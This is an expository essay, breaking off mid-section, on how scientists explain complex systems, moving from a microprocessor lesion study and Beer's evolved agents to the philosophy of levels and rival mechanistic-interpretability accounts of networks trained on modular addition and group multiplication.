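Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs from a processor in many ways. Nerve cells have far more inputs than transistors, signals in the brain are analogue, and many of its processes run in parallel. They say one should be sceptical about generalising from one to the other. But they also argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has a single type of transistor, no randomness and few modules, and because the simulation allows any experiment.

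In at least one respect, a microprocessor is harder to study than a brain. A general-purpose processor runs everything through the same few circuits, one instruction after another, which makes it close to the worst case for inferring function from damage. Jonas and Kording say that the functional specialisation of a large mammalian brain far exceeds that of the chip. A neuroscientist would learn more from damage to a specialised brain region than from a stuck transistor. However, brains can reorganise after damage, so the loss of a region that matters may have no lasting effect.

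*The heuristic of decomposition and localization* follows the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson in describing the assumption behind such research. To make the problem manageable, researchers divide a system into parts and assign each a function. They assume that a component's properties depend more on interactions within its subsystem than on interactions between subsystems. The chip satisfies this assumption fairly well if it is divided into subsystems such as the adder and registers, but not if it is divided into a part for each game.

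The lesion test therefore does not show that complex systems cannot be explained through their parts. *Getting over Atomism* criticises the kind of reasoning that would lead to that conclusion, which it calls a holist inference. Holists observe that a part's behaviour depends on context and on a network of interactions, and infer that nobody can divide the system into parts with functions. The chip is a counterexample, because engineers divided it into functional parts before they built it, even though a transistor's effect on a game depends heavily on context.

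Jonas and Kording say that their lesions would have meant much more if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. For the invented fault, a program that only added numbers would have been enough. After trying many pairs of numbers, an experimenter would notice that the answer is 16 too large whenever the eights column has nothing to carry, and could then easily work out what the damaged circuit normally does. Jonas and Kording deliberately kept to the games because neuroscientists can seldom make an animal perform a single computation. This makes the test fair to the methods as people used them, but weak evidence about what the methods could do with better tasks.

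Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* proposes describing what each module does, then using the wiring diagram to combine the descriptions, which might produce an account that would satisfy an engineer. This requires knowing what the modules are, and nobody has established that for the brain, or even that the brain has a hierarchy like the chip's. The recommendation to check the adjacent level has the same limit. Checking would have easily corrected the lesion result, but only because somebody already knew there were gates and instructions to look for.

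### One agent, two analyses

The chip has a known answer at every level because people designed it. The experimenter knows the exact equations of a network that evolves inside a computer, but nobody planned what the network's parts are for.

Randall Beer and Paul Williams analysed such a network in *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2015). The network controls a simulated agent that moves left and right while two circles fall towards it, one after the other. Whether the agent should catch or avoid the second circle depends on which of the two is larger, so it has to retain information about the first. Beer had earlier evolved an agent to catch circles and avoid diamonds, described in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, but that agent could judge each object separately.

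Beer and Williams analysed their agent twice, once with information theory and once with dynamical systems theory. Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. They used it to trace how information about the circles flowed through the agent and combined into a decision. Dynamical systems theory treats the agent's state at any moment as a point and uses the equations to work out where the point will move. They used it to describe the geometry and timing of the paths that lead to each decision.

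A much simpler invented agent shows how the two analyses fit together. It should catch the later circle if it is smaller. The earlier circle has size 2 or 4, the later one has size 1, 3 or 5, and all six combinations are equally likely. The agent has one neuron, with activity x. The earlier circle sets x to its own size, and the later circle subtracts its size from x. The activity then changes according to

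dx/dt = 4x − x³

This has three resting points, −2, 0 and 2. Any positive x moves to 2 and any negative x to −2, so 0 is the boundary between two outcomes. The agent catches the circle if x ends at 2 and avoids it if x ends at −2. For example, after circles of sizes 4 and 3, x is 1 and then grows to 2, so the agent correctly catches the smaller circle.

| Moment | Possible values of x | Bits about the earlier circle's size | Bits about the correct decision |
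|---|---|---|---|
| After the earlier circle | 2, 4 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Just after the later circle | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| After settling | −2, 2 | 0.08 | 1 |

The 0.08 in the top row is above zero because a large earlier circle raises the chance that the next will be smaller from one half to two thirds. This change reveals very little. Just after the later circle, an x of 3 or −3 still shows the earlier circle's size, but an x of 1 or −1 could have come from either size. Most of the remaining information about that size is then lost, because 1 and 3 both move to 2.

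### Where the analyses meet and where they part

The two analyses have to agree on such numbers because both describe the same paths. The neuron must lose information about which circle it was when paths from different circles merge, but it can keep that information while the paths stay apart. Suppose an information analysis gave 0.2 bits for what x contained about the earlier circle after settling, and 0.4 bits a little later, with no new input. One of the analyses would contain a mistake, because under the equation x cannot by itself restore a difference between paths that have merged.

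The check is harder to apply to an agent with a body, but also more useful. If the neurons regained information about a circle that had already disappeared, this might be because the circle had made the agent move. The agent's new position would affect how the next circle looked, and the information would return through the sensors. In that case, the researcher would have been wrong to treat the neurons alone as the system. *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, another of Beer's abstracts, argues that the proper unit of analysis for behaviour is the brain, body and environment together.

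The analyses still differ because the number of bits depends on the set of trials as well as the agent, while the equation does not depend on the trials. If the earlier circle had size 4 in nine trials out of ten, x would contain 0.47 bits about its size instead of 1, even though the agent and the equation would be unchanged. Two laboratories using different sets of trials could therefore get different values for the same agent without either making an error.

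The equations and the list of trials are enough to calculate every number of bits in the table, but the equations cannot be recovered from the bits, which would be the same if the possible values of x after the earlier circle were −7 and 100. This insensitivity to the particular values is also an advantage of information theory, because it can reveal that two agents with different equations solve a task in the same way.

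The two interpretations describe the agent's behaviour differently. In information-processing terms, the agent remembers the size of one circle and compares it with the next. In dynamical terms, one circle moves x to a point from which the next may or may not push it across a boundary, with no mention of remembering or comparing. These descriptions are compatible as long as people on both sides accept the same numbers. They would conflict if someone added that the agent has no internal representation of the missing circle.

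An experiment can partly test that claim. If we change x from 2 to 4 between the circles and then drop a circle of size 3, the agent will catch it instead of avoiding it, exactly as if the earlier circle had been larger. That seems a good reason to call x a memory of size. A sceptic can accept this result, which also follows from the equation, but reply that a memory has to do more, such as be available for other tasks. More measurements of the agent won't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the word "memory" requires.

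In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer treats the two theories as lenses for examining any system. He asks what kinds of explanation each provides and how they relate, rather than which is right. But if a lens works on any system, using it successfully doesn't show that the system is of a special kind. Beer makes this point about the dynamical approach, which he favors, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, where he writes that the mere mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. The same is true of information, since a thermometer contains information about the weather but few people would say that it thinks.

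Brancazio and Meyer (2023) argue in *Minimal model explanations of cognition* that Beer's agents can reveal misconceptions about what certain behaviours require, where people had expected internal representations to play a role. A single agent that produces a behaviour without some ingredient refutes the claim that the behaviour is impossible without it. This doesn't show that animals produce the behaviour without that ingredient, and in the comparison task the two analyses leave open whether the agent does.

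### Does the world come in levels?

Both analyses of the agent use the same variables, so they are two perspectives on it rather than two levels. Some philosophers think levels are a poor guide to any system. In a 2012 paper, Angela Potochnik and Brian McGill object to the idea that everything at one level consists of things from the level below. A pond, for instance, contains fish, but it also contains dissolved oxygen that is not part of any organism. Causes also cross levels, since a lack of oxygen molecules can kill the fish. Potochnik and McGill prefer scales of size and time, which researchers can measure without assuming that nature comes in layers.

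Even the chip doesn't divide into levels as neatly as its textbook description suggests. Some transistors connect a register directly to a shared set of wires and aren't part of any logic gate, so the next level up from them is either a register or no particular component.

The philosopher Carl Craver keeps the idea of levels but applies it only within a given mechanism. One thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of the mechanism in question. A gate is at a lower level than the adder it belongs to, but whether it is at the same level as a spring in the joystick has no answer. This definition is enough for a cross-check, which needs a mechanism, its parts and the larger mechanism it belongs to. It leaves out Wimsatt's broader claim that regularities across nature cluster at certain sizes. It also gives little help at the start of an investigation, when nobody knows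 yet what the working parts are.

Wimsatt accepts that dividing a system into levels fails in causal thickets, where people disagree even about where a process takes place. An agent whose movements change what it sees is a little like this, because its information about an earlier circle could be in its neurons, its position or both. But a process that is hard to locate can still be explained. Zednik (2011) argues that some dynamical explanations, including Beer's of the agent that avoids diamonds, do describe mechanisms, which are spread across brain, body and environment.

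Potochnik's objection weakens the cross-check less than one might expect, because two models can conflict without being on neighbouring levels or on levels at all. But the researcher loses definite advice on which other model to build. "Go one level up and one level down" becomes "try another scale", which leaves a great many to choose from.

### Can perspectives always be joined?

Perspectivism is the view that scientists always describe a system from a limited perspective, so no single description is complete. It does not settle whether these descriptions can be combined. Sandra Mitchell, a philosopher of science, defends integrative pluralism, the view that scientists need several partial models and must combine them to explain a particular case.

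One of Mitchell's examples is the division of labour among social insects. In a honeybee colony, some workers forage while others tend the larvae. In one model, the cause is genetic differences in what prompts a bee to start a task. In another it is learning, and in a third it is where bees happen to find work. Each model describes what one cause would do if it acted alone. All three causes may operate in a real colony, so the models conflict only if somebody presents one as the whole explanation. Mitchell doesn't expect a general theory of how the causes combine, because this may differ between species.

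Javier Suárez and Roger Deulofeu discuss a case that is harder to reconcile with integration. Their 2019 example is a model of how some bacteria persist in human hosts for decades, in which host and bacteria are in an equilibrium where no strain can gain by behaving differently. They argue that the mathematical properties of the equilibrium explain the persistence, rather than the mechanism that brings it about. If so, adding the mechanism answers a different question and does not complete the explanation. They don't oppose integration in general. In a later paper with a third author, on the stability of microbial communities, they defended an integrative pluralist view, because the explanation there needed both the mathematics of the network and how the species interact.

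Both readings fit the invented agent. It will make the same decisions if we replace 4x − x³ with any other curve that pushes positive values of x towards one resting point and negative values towards another. Someone who agrees with Suárez and Deulofeu about the bacteria could therefore say that the boundary at 0 explains the decisions and the exact curve is irrelevant. A supporter of Mitchell could reply that the boundary explains nothing about circles unless we add that each circle moves x by its own size. That reply seems right if we are asking why the agent catches this particular circle, but the boundary is enough to explain why its decisions survive small changes to the curve.

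## Modular addition: rival explanations of one small neural network

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. Anyone can read every weight afterwards, but nobody designed the parts, as with Beer's agent. Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, is a convenient task for studying such networks because mathematicians understand it completely and a tiny network can learn it. From 2023 onwards, several groups published explanations of how networks do it, some of which contradict each other.

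### What counts as a level in a network

Researchers who study networks at several levels usually start from Marr. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), by He and colleagues, recommends using his three levels to design and discuss studies, but acknowledges that one study may not cover all three. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), by Ku and colleagues, pairs each level with existing tools: mathematical models for the task, cognitive psychology for the algorithm, and neuroscience for the weights and units. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from Marr.

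*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without some interpretation, we can say only that a trained network's lists of numbers are its representation and its calculation is its algorithm, which is true of every network. Some earlier authors applied Marr's levels to the learning process instead, where the algorithm is the learning rule that a programmer wrote.

For modular addition, five descriptions are useful.

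| Description | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Which sums the network gets right |
| Algorithm | The steps from two numbers to an answer |
| Circuits | The groups of neurons that carry out each step |
| Weights | The numbers that connect the neurons |
| Course of training | When each of these appeared |

Only some of these are levels in Wimsatt's sense. Neurons are parts of circuits, and circuits are parts of the network. Behaviour and algorithm are both descriptions of the whole network, as Marr's levels are. Including training extends the system's boundary in time, like letting the simulated vegetation adapt for thirty years.

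### Adding on a circle

To find (a + b) mod p, one adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do this with p = 113. They reported that it places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and gives each possible answer c a score:

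score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the top score at every frequency.

With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8 and the answer is 1. Two frequencies give these scores:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
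|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.38. Adding the second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because answers close to the right one on one circle are further from it on the other. With p = 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015. The main network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, scores 2.6.

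The network starts with a separate angle for each input and has to combine them. One way is to use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, where x is the angle for input a and y is the angle for input b. This requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Most of a network's operations only add, so researchers have disagreed about where this multiplication happens.

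### Evidence from the weights and from removing frequencies

The network represents each input as a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding had noticeable strength at only six frequencies, and later stages made significant use of five of them. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency, so researchers could sort these neurons into one circuit per frequency. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, almost perfectly described how the neurons affected the scores.

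Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any of the five increased the loss significantly, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they instead removed the ten patterns from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network gets by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

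These removals are more informative than the ones on the microprocessor, because Nanda and colleagues had a formula that specified which frequencies mattered and what each contributed, and the removals could have contradicted it. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors without an account of what each one did.

The formula also accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. But most of this evidence concerns the network's inputs and the neurons' outputs. There is weaker evidence for how the network combines the two angles into one, and a rival algorithm could differ at that step.

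### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a rival. It compares two transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, which calculates from the inputs how much weight to give each of them. Because it multiplied each input by a weight that depended on the inputs, this network could multiply inputs together. The other had fixed attention weights, so at that stage it could only add the inputs.

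Zhong and colleagues gave the name Clock to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described. They attributed it to the network with ordinary attention, and attributed a different algorithm, the Pizza, to the other network. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which lies in the direction of half the sum of their angles or directly opposite. The network then has to double the angle, which it can do roughly with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons can easily produce absolute values because they use a rule called ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. If two neurons receive the same input with opposite signs, their outputs add up to its absolute value.

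The resulting score has an extra factor:

score(c) = sum over k of |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With p = 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. With k = 1, the Clock gives that answer a score of 1 for all three pairs, but the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The numbers 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre, where small errors can easily change the answer.

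Both networks answered every sum correctly, so Zhong and colleagues couldn't distinguish the algorithms by accuracy. Instead, they looked for quantities for which the two formulas give different values.

| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the scores' sensitivity to a and to b | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

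Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to how much it varies across all pairs. A value near zero means that a − b almost determines the score, as the Pizza predicts.

They also isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and compared its scores with each formula. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Even if a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would still explain 81 per cent of the variance, because the extra factor would average 2/π and its square ½, and (2/π)²/½ is about 0.81. A researcher who considered only the Clock formula might therefore have accepted it because it fitted so well.

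Zhong and colleagues then varied how far the attention weights could depart from fixed values. Networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock fairly sharply as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks probably combined the two. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues left the others for later work, so neither algorithm explains most of the networks they trained.

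### Is the difference real?

If similar networks trained on the same data learn different algorithms, what researchers learn about one network may not apply to the next. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that they don't. They examined each neuron's input before the ReLU and grouped the neurons by frequency. Let θa and θb be the angles of the two numbers. They modelled a neuron's input as

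cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ′)

where the shifts φ and φ′ vary from neuron to neuron. If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, two quantities determine the inputs of the whole group: cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the group's activity forms a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the group needs four quantities, and its activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

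Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variance in the group they examined. They found a torus only in a different design, which receives the two embeddings side by side without adding them. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

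Their theorem rules out the Clock only because it assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. Their survey of 703 trained networks makes the same assumption when it estimates φ and φ′, so it adds less support than its size suggests. The two-dimensional fit and the count of holes in the shapes (a disc has none, a circle has one) don't depend on that assumption, and they are good evidence that networks with ordinary attention also begin with a disc. But two networks can process the same disc differently afterwards, so we still need an explanation for why Zhong and colleagues measured such different outputs.

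The explanations of single neurons conflict in a similar way. Nanda and colleagues described the neurons with products of waves, while McCracken and colleagues found that sums fit better in the first layer. Part of the conflict may come from measuring on different sides of the ReLU, because a nonlinear function can turn a sum into a product. For example, squaring cos x + cos y gives an expression containing 2 cos x cos y, which equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). The ReLU is also nonlinear, so the network could have a sum before it and a product after it.

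*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by McCracken and colleagues, gives a more abstract description of what the networks have in common. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, it finds that networks of several designs approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders from several divisions can determine a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The networks work more loosely, with each frequency narrowing the possible answers to those that lie close together on its circle. In the network with p = 113, a wrong answer 16 places from the right one is within 20 degrees of it on three of the five circles, but 131 degrees away on the circle for k = 52.

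At this level the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm, because both narrow the answer one circle at a time. The abstract description leaves out whether a − b affects the score, so it doesn't resolve the original disagreement, but it helps explain why circular structure is so common. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds a few dominant frequencies even in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one after another.

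### Shuffling cards: matrices or cosets

Modular addition is the simplest of a large family of tasks that involve combining two members of a group. A mathematical group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to find the single shuffle that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. They proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes c, and scores c by the trace of the result, which is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The right answer has the largest trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the earlier formula is a special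 case.

The scores supported this account, since two sets of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of their variance. The first set, called standard, represents each shuffle as a four-by-four matrix. The second represents each shuffle as a single number, 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the part of the scores that the two sets explained, the loss fell by 70 per cent.

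In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except where the matrices were single numbers. Almost every neuron divided the shuffles into cosets, which here are sets such as "all shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5".

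In one example, a neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place where the first shuffle puts card 1, and subtracts the value of the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 5. If the two places are the same, card 1 ends in place 5 and the result is zero. If the first shuffle puts card 1 in place 2 and the second moves a card from place 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4. The neuron fires, which rules out every answer that moves card 1 to place 5. If the two places are swapped, the result is −4 and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Enough neurons like these can identify the complete shuffle.

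Both groups could explain the scores because the two algorithms produce nearly the same ones. For the standard matrices, the trace equals the number of cards a shuffle leaves in place, minus one. If the correct shuffle and a candidate answer put three cards in the same places, the trace for that candidate is 2. A network that counted matching places would rank the answers in the same order. The correlation between scores and traces therefore cannot show whether the network multiplies matrices.

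Stander and colleagues looked for predictions that only their coset account made. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, so that −4 became 4, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. That account predicts this because the ReLU discards half the useful signals, and they saw no reason to expect it if the network multiplied matrices. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs left it perfect.

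### Proof as a test of an explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained the ReLU step, and Stander and colleagues had not determined which of many possible sets of values the network uses.

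The missing structure is a set of points, which for the standard matrices are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Applying a shuffle's matrix rearranges the points in the same way that the shuffle rearranges the cards. Each pair of points corresponds to a neuron, or to several that act as one. Wu and colleagues proved that if one input's effect on a neuron fits both the matrix and coset descriptions, that effect must come from a set of this kind.

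Their account also explains why networks learn the standard matrices much more often than another set of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Five points make 25 ordered pairs, so a circuit for the standard matrices needs at least 25 neurons. The other set needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how accurate it is without trying every input. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the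 lead is larger than this difference, the real network must answer correctly.

In the example with p = 7, the lead of 1.60 depends only on a + b − c, so it is the same for all 49 pairs and the program needs to calculate it only once. If the real network can reduce this lead by at most 1.5 for some pair, its answer for that pair is certainly right. If it could reduce the lead by 1.7, the proof guarantees nothing for that pair, although the answer may still be right.

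For shuffles there are 14,400 possible pairs. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and compared three programs.

| Program | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Use the coset explanation | 0% | not given |
| Use the sets of points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent because it was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the others. Wu and colleagues found that many of the failed networks departed from the explanation, for example because some pairs of points had no neurons. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. The account therefore unifies the earlier ones for roughly half the networks.

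A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is in its favour. The coset program had to use worst-case assumptions about everything the coset explanation left open, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of these may have been stricter than necessary. Gross and colleagues found that small errors with no clear structure also add up and can ruin a bound. However, Wu and colleagues took a network that the coset explanation could not fit and repeated on it the experiments that Stander and colleagues had used to support that explanation. The results again favoured the coset explanation, so those experiments could have supported it even where it was false.

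*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. But a good bound doesn't rule out other explanations, and neither do interchange interventions, which copy activity from one run of a network into another. The proofs for shuffles don't settle the choice between the Clock and the Pizza either. For modular addition, Wu and colleagues cite Yip and colleagues, who bounded the network's error using a different description of its ReLU neurons.

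### Why the network generalises so late

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose suddenly to almost 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This late generalisation is called grokking.

Accuracy alone suggests that the network learned to add at about that point. Nanda and colleagues also tracked two kinds of loss. The restricted loss uses only the five final frequencies, so it falls as the circular algorithm develops. The excluded loss leaves out those five and measures performance on the training pairs, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

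| Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | The network memorises its training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | The remains of memorisation disappear |

The circular algorithm therefore developed long before it improved the answers on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, part of the training rule that constantly shrinks the weights. Memorising thousands of separate answers requires larger weights than the circular algorithm does, so weight decay favours the algorithm and later removes the memorised answers.

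This circuit account explains one network's history well, but only after training, because both measures require the final frequencies. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the sudden change will come. The account also doesn't explain why training finds waves at all, or why it settles on frequencies 14 and 35 rather than others.

Researchers who study training dynamics start from the learning rule and ask which solution it favours. McCracken and colleagues cite a proof that the solution with waves maximises the margin, which is the right answer's lead for weights of a given size. Wu and colleagues note that this kind of proof covers networks whose neurons square their inputs, so it doesn't directly apply to ReLU networks. McCracken and colleagues also cite work that links the search for a large margin to grokking. This link agrees with the circuit account of weight decay, since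 shrinking the weights favours solutions that get a large lead from small weights.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a "lottery ticket mechanism" to explain how the frequencies emerge. The term usually means that parts of a network that happen to start with favorable weights come to dominate during training. That would fit Chughtai and colleagues' observation that networks with different random starting weights learned different sets of matrices, in a different order.

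*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) compares these networks with the predictions of neural collapse, a general theory of how trained classifiers arrange their answers. The theory predicts that p answers will spread over p − 1 dimensions (58 for p = 59), but networks trained on modular addition arrange them on a circle in two dimensions. The paper also reports that the last layer usually becomes organised before the embedding does, so a single date for when "the circuit" formed leaves out the order in which its parts developed.

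The two approaches could still conflict over weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning a pressure towards simpler solutions. They cite Thilak and colleagues, who argue that an irregularity in training can cause grokking without explicit regularisation. The two findings are compatible if the irregularity itself acts as regularisation, which Nanda and colleagues think possible. A network that grokked while its memorised answers remained intact would be strong evidence against the circuit account.

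Grokking also varies with the amount of training data and the task. With enough data, the gap between training pairs and unseen pairs disappears. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking becomes weaker as the number of inputs to add rises from two to five. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) finds that the number of dominant frequencies is a good measure of progress for modular addition. For modular multiplication, it finds that a better measure is whether the network's waves are mainly sines or mainly cosines.

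## Matching an algorithm to a network: when agreement comes too easily

Researchers who disagreed about modular addition had to devise new tests for each explanation. Causal abstraction is a test that works for any algorithm with explicit steps. Researchers change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether the two still give the same answer. If they always do, the algorithm counts as a description of what the network computes. The test compares two of Marr's levels, the algorithm and the hardware that is supposed to run it.

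### Swapping part of a calculation

A common test case comes from research on animals and children. Given four items, the answer is yes if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. An algorithm could first work out F, whether the first two are equal, and L, whether the last two are equal. It would then answer yes if F and L match.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network for this task, with weights they chose by hand. Suppose the items are small whole numbers. The first four neurons hold x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, with zero in place of any negative value. The first two neurons therefore add up to a, the gap between the first two items, and the other two add up to b, the gap between the last two. The rest of the network calculates

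|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

and answers no if the result is above zero.

An alignment map specifies which internal states stand for which variable. Here the first two neurons stand for F, which is true when both are zero, and the other two stand for L. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace the state that stands for one variable with the corresponding state from a run on another input, the source.

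| Run | First four neurons | Result | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 3, 3, 5, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.03 | no | F true, L false: no |
| Source: 1, 5, 2, 2 | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0.04 | no | F false, L true: no |
| Base with F from source | 0, 4, 0, 3 | −5.93 | yes | F false, L false: yes |

The answer to both inputs is no, so the network could not have produced its yes by repeating either answer. The algorithm correctly predicts the change.

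A wrong map can pass some of these tests. If we let the first neuron alone stand for F, this swap changes nothing, because that neuron is zero in both runs. But if the source began with 5, 1 instead of 1, 5, the first neuron would be 4 and the map would pass. Researchers therefore report interchange-intervention accuracy, which the benchmark *MIB* (2025) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

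Trained networks rarely keep each gap in its own neuron. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. Copying either neuron would change both gaps. But half the sum of the two neurons is a, and half their difference is b, so we can convert the state into a and b, replace a, and convert it back. In the swap above, (3, −3) becomes a = 0 and b = 3. Replacing a with 4 and converting back gives (7, 1).

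An alignment map is a reversible translation of the network's state into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to learn the map from examples. A program adjusts the map until the swaps give the answers the algorithm requires. The original method allowed only rotations, and a rotation was enough to find F and L in a network trained on the equality task.

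### A map that can do all the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if the map can be any reversible translation. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer.
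- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

An invented network that has memorised the equality task shows how this can happen. If every item is 0 or 1, there are 16 possible inputs. The network stores each input as a number from 0 to 15 and looks up the answer in a table, so it never compares two items. Each combination of F and L covers a group of four inputs, so we can translate every stored number into a value of F, a value of L and a position within the group.

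If the base is 0010, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is no. If we make F false and translate back, we get the number for an input in which both pairs differ, such as 0110. The table's answer for 0110 is yes, as the algorithm requires. The comparison of pairs takes place entirely in the map, which always leads to an entry with the right F and L. Since all the entries are correct, every other swap works too.

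Geiger and colleagues point out that philosophers had met this problem before. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost anything implements a computation if the rules for matching physical states to computational ones are loose enough. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the same causal relationships as the parts of the computation. Interchange interventions test this requirement, but the theorem shows that it excludes very little if people may choose the parts freely.

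### Random networks that pass

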